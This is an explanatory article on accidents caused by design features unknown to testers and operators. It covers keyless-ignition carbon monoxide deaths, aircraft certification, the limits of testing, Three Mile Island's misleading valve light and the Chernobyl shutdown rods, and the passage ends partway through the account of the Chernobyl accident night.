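# Accidents caused by design features that testers and operators did not know existed

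## Why a design feature can be invisible to the people who test and run a system

Some accidents happen while every part of a machine works as designed. Its testers or operators do not know about one of its behaviors, so they act on a mistaken understanding of the machine, and people get hurt. Such accidents have occurred in power stations, aircraft, hospitals and rocketry. Maintenance does little to prevent them because there is no damage for inspectors to find.

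Cars with keyless ignition are an example. In a car with an ordinary key, as Fortune (2018) explained, the driver has to turn and remove the key to stop the engine. In a keyless car the driver presses a button, and if the driver forgets, many models will idle indefinitely, even after the key fob has left the car. Some drivers walk indoors with the fob, assuming the engine is off, and carbon monoxide fills the house. The Truth About Cars' *With New Technology Comes New Ways to Die* (2019) reported 37 deaths since 2005. In one death that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated, the engine kept running while the fob was in a second-floor living room. The car, a 2006 Lexus, had a warning chime, but investigators who tested a similar car found the chime no louder than the idling engine, according to Fleet Management Weekly. Toyota,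 which makes Lexus cars, may well have been right when it told The New York Times (2019) that its keyless system "meets or exceeds all relevant federal safety standards".

A cracked exhaust pipe can also poison people with carbon monoxide, but a mechanic can find the crack and replace the pipe, making the car as safe as its designers intended. In the keyless car, the mechanic would find nothing to replace, and a new ignition unit of the same type would behave the same way, so the design itself has to change. Ford's keyless cars now shut the engine down after 30 minutes of idling if the fob is not in the vehicle, and General Motors added a shutoff in a 2015 recall at a cost of $5 per car, The New York Times reported.

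The engine's ability to keep running without its key is a *design feature*, a behaviour that follows from how the makers built the system rather than from a broken part. It is a *hidden feature* if the people who test, certify or operate the system do not know of it, whether or not anyone else does. Toyota's engineers presumably knew the engine could keep running, but the driver upstairs did not. A running engine in a closed garage is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. The *trigger* is the combination of inputs, timing and conditions that makes the hidden feature act, in this case a driver who forgets to press the button and walks away. The chime is a *status indicator*, a light, display or alarm from which operators infer the state of the equipment. A driver who comes back after ten minutes, finds the engine running and thinks no more of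 it has had a *precursor event*, an incident that shows the hazard without the full harm.

Hidden features played a part in accidents and incidents including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine, the Ariane 5 rocket, Air France 447, Fukushima Unit 1, Asiana 214, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a series of airliner cases from 2023 to 2026.

### From the designer to the manual

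Several documents and groups of people stand between the designer who creates a behaviour and the operator who encounters it. In aviation, this sequence is documented in some detail. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how a manufacturer may show that the systems of a transport aeroplane are safe. The FAA is the US *certifier* for aircraft. A certifier is the authority, or the person acting for it, that approves a design before use.

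The designer's intentions first become written requirements. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, then that the design meets them. If no requirement mentions a behaviour, such as a side effect of the order in which two computers start up, engineers have nothing to check it against, and it can go unexamined.

In the hazard analysis, which comes next, engineers go through the system function by function, ask what would follow if each were lost or went wrong, and grade the result from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The analysis deals with functions and leaves implementation details aside, so somebody must already have listed a behaviour as a function. The guidance does not overlook design features altogether, because it tells engineers to consider how a healthy system responds to abnormal outside conditions. But its terms focus more on breakage. In the FAA definitions,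 a failure means that a component "no longer functions as intended". A mistake in the requirements or the design is an "error", which does not count as a failure, although analysts must consider the conditions that errors cause.

The standard tools have a similar bias. Fault trees and failure-mode tables work best when a cause sits in one component. The draft *RIL-1101* (2014), a technical paper on hazards in digital safety systems, rates them ineffective for pervasive causes, and engineering mistakes in complex digital systems tend to be pervasive. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says most such tools are 50 to 70 years old and make incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. She is promoting her own replacement method, but the regulators' documents support her on the narrower point about design errors.

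The severity grade given to a behaviour determines how closely it is examined afterwards. For a "minor" condition, the applicant needs little more than the initial assessment and an appraisal of the design and its installation, whereas a "catastrophic" one requires a detailed safety analysis. A feature graded too low is therefore documented but gets little further scrutiny.

The analysis comes before the tests and determines what they cover. The FAA expects applicants to show safety chiefly by analysis and to support it with ground, flight or simulator tests "where necessary". Existing standards and precedent also limit the severity of the weather and other outside conditions that applicants need to consider. So the tests may cover only part of the *operating conditions*, the range of inputs and environments in which people will use the system.

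The certifier then judges what the applicant has submitted. An FAA engineer can question any line of the analysis and ask for more, but has no obvious reason to ask about a behaviour that the file does not mention. The last step is the flight manual, which must include the crew actions that the safety analysis relied on. If the analysis relied on no crew action for a feature, this rule does not require the manual to mention it, and if the manual omits it, pilots will not learn of it there.

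### Three routes by which a feature stays hidden

Features drop out of this sequence because nobody wrote the behaviour down, because somebody wrote it down but did not pass it on, or because people knew of it and judged it irrelevant.

A system may behave in ways that nobody wrote down and that even its designers don't know about, so a search of the company's files will not reveal them. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its own reviewers, treats this as normal in digital control equipment. According to the guidance, such systems, apart from a few relatively simple ones, "cannot be fully tested", and engineers cannot completely know how they may fail. The guidance lists unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions and emergent behaviour among the sources of trouble, especially where systems share networks or power supplies.

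Sometimes a feature is documented, but the people who test or run the system are not told about it. Commercial secrecy is one ordinary reason. When a company wants to modify an aircraft that another company designed, the original manufacturer may refuse to share its proprietary data. FAA guidance then expects the modifier to do its own safety assessment of the affected parts, which may miss things the manufacturer already knows. Disclosure duties, which legally require a designer to tell certifiers or operators how a system behaves, mainly help with features that are documented but not shared.

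Safety analysts often have good reason to dismiss a known behaviour as irrelevant, and they could not finish an analysis without doing so. The FAA lets applicants exclude a failure mode as "not foreseeable" if any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not occur, but applicants may not use probability calculations to reach that conclusion. Once the certifier accepts the exclusion, the analysis no longer covers that failure mode. The quality of the analysis then depends on how well experienced people can imagine the conditions the equipment will encounter, and experience is a less reliable guide when the equipment is new.

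A regulator can weigh a hazard while the people exposed to it remain unaware, as happened with keyless cars. *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff*, an article on a child-safety campaign's website, reports that NHTSA considered requiring an automatic shutoff in 2011 and rejected it. The agency saw no good way to choose the time limit, and pointed out that some drivers leave the air conditioning on for a pet while they shop. The objection was real, though Ford's 30-minute limit is one answer to it. Drivers who had never heard of the hazard went on relying on the fob in their pocket.

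### Why tests miss it

Suppose that a trigger turns up in 1 test in 10,000, and that testers draw their tests independently and at random from the operating conditions. The probability that *n* tests all miss the trigger is 0.9999ⁿ. A campaign of 1,000 tests, which may look thorough, therefore has about a 90.5% chance of missing the trigger.

| Number of tests | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 trigger | Chance if the rig cannot produce the trigger | Chance if the tester knows the trigger and sets it up |
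|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 0% |

The 1-in-10,000 column is the optimistic one, because it assumes that every test is independent. Running the same script a thousand times is closer to running one test than a thousand. More testing adds nothing if the test setup cannot produce the conditions that trigger the failure. For example, an engine left idling on a test track won't poison anyone, because there is no bedroom above a garage for the exhaust to reach. Someone who already knows that the engine keeps running without the fob needs only one test, carrying the fob indoors and listening for the engine.

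Someone who knows about the feature also knows what to listen for. A tester has to provoke the behaviour and recognise it as wrong. If the specification has the engine run until the driver presses the button, a tester working from it would mark the running engine as a pass.

A system goes through far more trials in service than in testing. If a trigger occurs on 1 in 10,000 flights, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day will encounter it about once every ten days.

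Equipment on which lives depend must have a much lower chance of failure than 1 in 10,000. The FAA limits the probability of a catastrophic condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated at NASA in 1993 how long it would take to confirm a figure of that order by testing alone. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so one copy on test would run for some 1.14 million years before its first expected failure. Ten copies would need about 114,000 years and ten thousand copies 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

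Correcting faults as they appear does not make the method practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and that the last of the 23 faults would take around 340,000 years to appear. They found that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing on a rig that can try an input every tenth of a second, but flight controls take ten or more inputs a second.

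### Random failures and systematic design errors

Engineers have long protected equipment against breakage by fitting two or three of each part, but how well this works depends on whether a failure is random or systematic. The international standard IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in the mailing list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*, calls this definition incomplete, citing stray photons that alter a bit in memory. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors, according to the standard's definition as reproduced in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014). Because documentation is on this list, informing operators can sometimes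 remove the cause. Engineers can predict the rate of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones, according to a note in the standard quoted in another post in *Systematic and random error in systems*.

A *systematic design error* is a fault present in every copy of a design, so an identical backup fails in the same way. If a device breaks at random on 1 flight in 10,000, two of them with separate power supplies and wiring will both break on the same flight about once in 100 million flights. But if the design contains an error that a particular input triggers on 1 flight in 10,000, both copies receive that input and respond to it as designed, without either one breaking. The pair therefore goes wrong as often as a single device would, and adding more copies doesn't help. The NRC identifies identical software and identical designs in redundant equipment as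 a vulnerability, and the FAA lists errors in requirements and design among the common causes that can defeat a backup.

One remedy is to make the copies different. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculated that, without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

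John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli acknowledge a dispute over how much such experiments prove, and add that they can only be run on fairly unreliable programs, because reliable ones would produce no shared failures to count. A hundred years of testing without a failure could miss a shared failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour. Separately written versions may still be safer than copies, but nobody can rely on a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying their individual rates.

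Teams that program separately from the same specification share its omissions, however careful they are, and a hidden feature may come from such an omission. US reactor rules therefore go beyond separate programming and call for protection systems that have, as far as practical, "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation". An *interlock* is a simple example. This device, often mechanical or electrical, blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands, and it does not contain the software's mistake. Its designer must have recognised the action as dangerous, but does not need to know which hidden feature might command it.

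## 1977–1979: the valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began with an ordinary breakage, when a valve that should have closed stayed open and let cooling water escape. The plant had pumps that could replace the lost water, but the operators turned them down. The instruments were working, but the light that operators took to show the valve's position showed only the command sent to it, and the water gauge rose when they expected it to fall as the plant lost water.

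### The pressurizer and its relief valve

The reactor, TMI-2, was a pressurized water reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Water circulates through the core of such a reactor at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at a little over 300 °C. In the steam generators, this water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. If the pressure in the core drops too far, the water around the fuel starts to boil. Fuel surrounded by steam can overheat even after the reactor has shut down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat.

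The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the first loop, with water in the bottom and a cushion of steam above it. Operators raise the pressure by heating the water and lower it by spraying water into the steam. In normal operation the tank holds the only steam in the loop, so its water level is a good guide to how much water the whole loop contains. TMI-2 had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel.

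The pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, sits on top of the tank and lets steam out if the pressure climbs too high. Current in a coil opens a small pilot valve, and system pressure then opens the main valve. When the control system cuts the current, both should close. If the main valve sticks open, operators can shut a block valve in the pipe between the tank and the PORV.

The control room originally had no light for the PORV. The owner, Metropolitan Edison, added one after the valve stuck open during an incident at TMI-2 a year before the accident. The light was on only when current flowed through the valve's coil, so it went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, even if the valve stayed open. It therefore could not show a repeat of the failure that had led the company to install it.

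### 28 March 1979

The first feedwater pump stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a copy of the official narrative from TMIA, a local citizens' group. Without feedwater, the steam generators could not remove the heat, and the safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. The water in the primary loop heated up and expanded, raising the pressure, and a few seconds later the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down about eight seconds after the pump stopped.

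At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the PORV to close. The control system cut the current and the light went out, but the valve stayed open.

Two minutes into the accident, the high pressure injection pumps came on automatically and began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The pressurizer level was already climbing. Between four and five minutes in, the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute to stop the pressurizer from filling completely. In the first 100 minutes some 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the water in the loop. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of the pumps' full flow but more than three times the reduced flow.

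There were other signs of an open valve. The pipe leading out of the PORV was hot, but it had been hot for weeks because of a small leak, and the operators discounted it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, reported in October 1979 that some of the relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell about an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed.

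Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew switched off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. At 6:22, after a supervisor had come in for the next shift, the crew shut the block valve, which stopped the leak. The PORV had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The top of the core was already out of the water, but almost another hour passed before the crew restored strong injection.

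The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It cited a study by the NRC, the nuclear regulator, which estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel might have melted. It also cited an analysis by Argonne National Laboratory, which suggested that the melting process assumed in that study was unlikely. Engineers who examined the core in the 1980s found that about half of it had melted, far more than the study's upper estimate. Very little of the most dangerous material escaped. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the first loop.

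### Why the level rose

When water leaks from a pipe at the bottom of the loop, the pressure and the pressurizer level fall together. The operators had learned to expect this, and it is correct for most leaks. But when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, steam leaves the tank first, the pressure there falls, and water from the rest of the loop moves up to take the steam's place. Once the pressure is low enough for the hottest water to boil, steam also forms in the reactor and the pipes. At the pressures TMI-2 reached, steam takes up about 20 times as much room as the same mass of water, so the boiling pushed the remaining water out of the way. The open valve made the pressurizer the easiest place for that water to go, so the tank filled while the core was running short of water.

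The gauge accurately measured the water level in the tank. Operators could use that level to judge how much water was in the whole loop only while the rest of the loop held no steam, and the stuck valve allowed steam to form there.

Training had also taught the operators to fear a full pressurizer. Operators call a loop completely filled with water "solid." It has no steam cushion, so a small change in temperature or volume produces a large change in pressure, which can damage the pipes. This is a real danger in normal operation. Mike Derivan, who was shift supervisor at another B&W plant, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that candidates who broke the rules on controlling injection would fail B&W's certification exam. He argues that the company taught the rule correctly for water leaks, but that neither B&W nor its competitor Westinghouse understood how the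 plant would respond to a leak from the steam space.

Before the accident, B&W's simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so practice on it could not have exposed the crew to the situation they met. The Kemeny Commission noted that the written procedure for a stuck-open PORV did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until somebody closed the block valve. TMI-2's operators knew in general terms that water boils when the pressure drops, but had no specific training in the danger this posed to the core. Metropolitan Edison believed that boiling had occurred in the incident a year earlier, but did not stress the hazard to the operators afterwards.

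### Davis-Besse and the warnings

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, on 24 September 1977, the same thing happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the B&W plant where Derivan was on shift. The feedwater supply failed, the PORV opened and stuck, and the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the crew had no direct indication that the valve was open and assumed it had closed. They turned off the injection pumps. Derivan says five licensed operators took part in that decision or went along with it without objecting.

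About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the Davis-Besse operators worked out what was happening and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power. Decay heat depends on a reactor's power before shutdown, so the core produced far less of it than TMI-2's later would, and it suffered no serious damage.

Four warnings could have reached the Three Mile Island crew before their own accident.

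Kelly, an engineer at B&W, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 pointing out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to the pressure. He suggested some guidelines and asked his colleagues for their thoughts. Derivan, who quotes from the memo, considers it too mild and says it did not explain that the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected. Another employee, Walters, replied on 10 November that he thought the operators had acted correctly given their training. He and the training department assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction when a plant lost coolant, although they had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse, a B&W reactor, almost seven weeks earlier.

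Another B&W engineer gave a blunter warning in a memo written more than a year before Three Mile Island. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He wanted the company to give operators clear instructions. The proposal stalled over a reasonable question, whether leaving the pumps running might itself harm the plant by filling it completely with water. B&W had not settled the question by March 1979.

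In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power utility, independently analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. His analysis went to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety. None of them notified the utilities, according to the Kemeny Commission.

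A few people in three organisations therefore knew of the hazard by early 1978. The operators at Three Mile Island were still unaware of it because no one who understood it had the job of telling them. Derivan recalls watching the television news three days after the accident and his disbelief that staff at Three Mile Island had not known what happened at his own plant.

The NRC's licensing reviews made the warnings easier to overlook because they concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and paid little attention to small leaks. The Reactor Safety Study of 1974, which the NRC already had, showed that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could lead to the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had operated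 by then.

### A valve with a position indicator

In 1974, a PORV stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant with Westinghouse reactors. The control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's actual position, and the operators found the fault in about three minutes.

| Plant | What the crew could see of the valve | Time until they isolated it |
|---|---|---|
| Beznau, 1974 | Its actual position | About 3 minutes |
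| Davis-Besse, 1977 | No direct indication that it was open | About 20 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Whether the control system had told it to close | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The three cases fall in the order one would expect, but they cannot show how much of the difference was due to the indicator, because the plants differed in design and the crews in experience. Davis-Besse also shows that a crew could reach the right answer from other readings, though an indicator of valve position removes the need for that reasoning. At Three Mile Island, an unlit light meant that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve was closed. The two meanings agree whenever the valve works, so years of normal operation would give an operator no reason to distinguish them. Misleading displays also confused the crews of Air France 447, Fukushima Unit 1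 and Asiana 214 decades later.

Westinghouse plants had a version of the same mistake built into their automatic protection. Many of them started emergency injection only when pressure and pressurizer level were both low, but a leak from the top of the pressurizer might never produce the low-level signal. The pumps could then fail to start automatically even if no operator misread anything. In April 1979 the NRC told these plants to make low pressure alone start the pumps.

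Published counts of earlier PORV failures differ. The most commonly repeated figure is 11 at B&W plants before March 1979, and the valve stuck open in nine of them. Totals of nine generally leave out the cases where it failed in some other way. Counts limited to B&W plants also leave out the failure at Beznau. By any of these counts, a stuck-open PORV was a familiar fault, and Three Mile Island had a block valve to deal with it.

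### Was it operator error?

The Kemeny Commission and Derivan agree that the core would have survived if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. The commission also found that the operators failed to heed signs other than the light. They had over two hours to do so, while the Davis-Besse crew had needed 20 minutes.

What this explains is disputed. Derivan's best evidence is that two crews at separate plants, about a dozen people by his reckoning, made the same early decision for the same reason. That would be unlikely if the fault lay in one careless or unusually weak crew. He compares the operators to drivers who learned on a simulator to steer the wrong way out of a skid on ice and were then blamed for the crash.

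Derivan goes further and accuses both official inquiries of avoiding the point. The second, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC, reported in 1980. Derivan speculates, with no document to support him, that both groups understood that B&W had misjudged its own reactor but left this out because it would have prejudiced a lawsuit between the plant's owners and B&W and raised doubts about other operating reactors. The lawsuit was settled in 1983 without a ruling on liability.

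Derivan is also unfair to the Kemeny Commission when he says its report lists operator error as a "fundamental cause". The commission used those words to describe the conclusion of other investigations. It accepted that leaving the pumps on would have kept the event small, but said this did not address the fundamental causes, which it looked for in the training, the procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Rogovin's group likewise counted misleading instruments and poor training among the things outside the operators' control. Derivan's criticism of the report's emphasis is better supported. The commission's findings on the accident mention that rising level and falling pressure had occurred together at Davis-Besse and that a TVA engineer had analysed the combination, but not that the reactor's designer had misunderstood it.

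"Operator error" accurately describes the last step, but the term does little to help prevent the next accident, because a different crew with the same training and the same panel had already made the same decision.

### What changed

The NRC set up its own Lessons-Learned Task Force alongside the Rogovin inquiry, and over about ten years it responded to all 44 of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations. Its regulations came to require that control rooms show directly whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. They also call for instruments that show unambiguously when the core is short of cooling, such as a meter for how close the water is to boiling. The TMI-2 crew had no such meter and had to infer the state of the core from the water level in a tank.

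The regulator had the reactor manufacturers analyse small leaks properly, and the industry rewrote its emergency procedures. The old procedures required operators to identify the accident before they could choose the right instructions. The new ones start from symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so a crew that has misidentified the cause should still be able to keep the core covered.

In December 1979 the utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects incident reports from member plants and circulates the significant ones to the others. The NRC created an office to analyse operating experience and appointed Carlyle Michelson, the TVA engineer whose warning had led to no action, as its first director.

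## 1983–1986: the Chernobyl shutdown rods that first raised power

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the reactor's emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the instruments registered a steep rise in power, and six seconds after that an alarm showed pressure building around the core as fuel channels burst. The explosion killed two workers, and acute radiation poisoning killed another 28 people, according to an overview in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

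The emergency shutdown button drove neutron-absorbing rods into the core. If the rods started from the very top, they could strengthen the chain reaction for several seconds before suppressing it. Engineers had measured this effect more than two years before the accident, but the control room staff did not know about it.

### Reactivity and the void coefficient

In a reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. *Reactivity* measures whether this chain reaction, and with it the reactor's power, is growing (positive), steady (zero) or shrinking (negative). More than 99% of the neutrons appear at once. The rest, a fraction called β, appear seconds later. Below 1β of reactivity, the chain reaction can grow only as fast as these late neutrons arrive, which gives people and control systems time to respond. Above 1β, it can grow without them, and power can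 multiply in a fraction of a second.

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK-1000, in which water boils as it flows up past the fuel. The chain reaction depends on slowed neutrons. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, so when the water turns to steam, fewer neutrons are lost and the chain reaction can speed up. At Three Mile Island, the water slowed the neutrons, so losing it stopped the chain reaction. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and the *void coefficient* is the change in reactivity for a given change in the amount of steam. If it is positive, extra steam raises power, which makes more steam.

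The effect of losing cooling water on an RBMK's reactivity changed as its fuel aged. A new core contained more than 200 fixed absorbers to limit the reactivity of the fresh fuel, and operators removed them as the fuel burned. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group usually called INSAG-7, gives the effect of losing all the water as −2β with fresh fuel and +4β to +5β after regular refuelling had begun. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by no more than 2β and then turn negative as the core dried out, so they expected the reactor to shut itself down.

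Measurements did not confirm this, but nobody properly investigated the discrepancy, according to a commission that N. A. Shteynberg chaired for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The IAEA printed the commission's 1991 report as an annex to INSAG-7. All the measurements came from reactors running above half power, and nobody had calculated the coefficient at lower power, where it turned out to be most dangerous.

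### Graphite below the absorber

Most of the reactor's 211 rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorber. When an operator raised the absorber out of the core, the graphite took its place and kept water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the effect of raising the rod.

The core was 7 m tall and the graphite displacer only 4.5 m long. With the rod at its highest position, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. As the rod started down, the absorber entered the top of the core and reduced reactivity there, while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and increased reactivity there.

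A rod took 18 seconds to travel the full distance because it fitted closely in a channel full of water. At that average speed, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water in about three seconds, but the absorber took more than 14 seconds to reach the same place. Engineers named this initial rise in reactivity the *positive scram effect*, after "scram", their term for an emergency shutdown.

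The design error was systematic, so having many rods gave no protection. In 1986 the Soviet authorities told the IAEA that the large number of rods made up for their slowness, but every rod that started from the top added reactivity at the bottom at the same time. A 1965 draft of the design had 68 emergency rods, and its absorbers were 7 m long, enough to cover the whole core. The final design for units such as Chernobyl 4 had 24 emergency rods and shorter absorbers.

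### What the engineers measured in 1983

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up Ignalina Unit 1, in Soviet Lithuania, and Chernobyl Unit 4 found the effect while calibrating the rods. The reactor's design institute described the findings in a letter of 2 February 1984, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. A single manual control rod raised reactivity by at most 0.01β. Four automatic control rods raised it by 0.03β, as did the 24 emergency rods when the engineers lowered them together.

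These values are small compared with the dangerous threshold of 1β, but the tests covered only the conditions in which the feature did least harm. They were run on new reactors, and an RBMK with fresh fuel has a negative void coefficient, so boiling could not amplify the rise as it would in an older core.

According to the letter, the effect occurs only if the rods start from the top and power is concentrated in the lower part of the core. In normal operation, up to a few dozen rods are already partway in. Their absorbers are in a region with plenty of neutrons, so when all the rods drop together, these rods cut reactivity at once and mask the rise caused by the others. The institute wrote that no full shutdown had ever shown the effect, and concluded that "we deal with a known phenomenon".

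The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK programme, expressed greater concern in a letter of 23 December 1983. It described a reactor that had dropped to half power, leaving few rods in the core and power unevenly distributed, and warned that an emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations," the institute added.

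The design institute proposed that operators should never fully withdraw more than 150 rods from an RBMK-1000, and should keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It also suggested redesigning the rods to remove the lower column of water. None of this happened before the accident. INSAG attributed the inaction to a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The 150-rod limit would not have been enough by itself. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have kept to it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, a state in which a shutdown could still have added reactivity near the bottom. In February 1977 the institute had proposed a different remedy, pushing short absorbers up into the lower core during an emergency shutdown, but most plants, including Chernobyl 4, never adopted it. The designers therefore seem to have foreseen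 the effect well before anyone measured it at Ignalina.

The mailing list for the 1984 letter included the directors of the Kursk, Chernobyl, Smolensk and Ignalina plants. The overview in Nuclear Engineering International is therefore wrong to suggest that the "operating community" never heard of the problem. According to the Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the managers knew but the staff did not.

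Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the nuclear safety regulations in the plant's safety report, and the regulator had to authorise each one. Shteynberg's commission found that Chernobyl's designers listed none, although the shutdown system and the void coefficient both violated the regulations. The regulator approved the report, so nobody devised measures to compensate for the violations.

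### Earlier signs in service

There had been signs of trouble before the measurements at Ignalina. In November 1975, a fuel channel failed at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK-1000, after the crew had run the reactor with very few rods in the core. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission later recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned the cause of the accident.

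Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* that before the accident, operators had occasionally seen alarms for high or fast-rising power just after an emergency shutdown. They could not explain these alarms and assumed they were false. The fast detectors that triggered them had no automatic recorder, and the detectors with recorders responded too slowly to catch a brief surge. V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote in 1987 that the ministry running the plants had paid too little attention to repeated alarms of this sort.

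### The operating reactivity margin

Operators had a measure related to the danger, the *operating reactivity margin*. This is the reactivity a reactor would gain if operators withdrew every rod still in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 30 might mean 30 rods fully inserted, or about 100 rods lowered 1.4 m each.

Chernobyl's procedures called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 during steady operation at full power. Running below 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. They knew that these limits kept enough rods in reserve to spread power evenly through a very large core. They did not know that a low margin also made the void coefficient more positive, or that it could reverse the effect of the shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission cites calculations made after the accident that show how quickly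 this reversal set in.

| Margin (standard rods) | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong fall in reactivity |
| About 15 | A fall of less than 1β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | A rise in reactivity during the first eight seconds |

An operator would have had little reason to guess this, because other Soviet reactors, such as the pressurized-water WWER, had no ban on fully withdrawing the rods.

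The control room had no gauge for the reactivity margin. A computer about 50 m from the control desk collected some 4,000 readings and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and its results were unreliable at low power. Operators could also estimate the margin from printed curves. According to Chernobyl NPP, that method would have given 15 or 16 rods at 1:00 a.m. on 26 April, just inside the limit.

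The designers did not connect the margin to an alarm or an automatic shutdown because they treated it as an aid to spreading power through the core. If they had recognised it as a safety limit, Soviet rules would have required equipment to enforce it. Years later, representatives of the Kurchatov Institute blamed an attitude from the military programme, where long operation without accidents had convinced people that correct instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe.

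### The night of 26 April

The crew was testing whether, if the plant lost outside power, a turbine that was still spinning could drive the cooling pumps until the backup generators took over. The test was supposed to run at 700 to 1,000 MW of heat, at most about 30% of full power. But the regional grid controller needed the electricity and kept the reactor at half power for about nine hours longer than planned.

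At 12:28 a.m., as an operator switched between control systems, power dropped to about 30 MW. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up for hours after a reactor reduces power. The crew withdrew more rods to compensate, and by about 1:00 a.m. had steadied the reactor at 200 MW. Dyatlov, who was in charge of the test, decided to run it at that level. Engineers later calculated from the magnetic tape that the margin just before the test was 8 rods.

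Almost all the rods were now at the top, so the shutdown system had few partly inserted absorbers to offset the rise. The core was 7 m tall and 11.8 m across, so large that distant parts barely affected one another. Xenon had collected in the middle, and the chain reactions above and below it were running almost independently. In some conditions, a layer as little as 0.7 m deep could sustain a chain reaction by itself. Reducing reactivity at the top therefore did little to restrain the chain reaction at the bottom.

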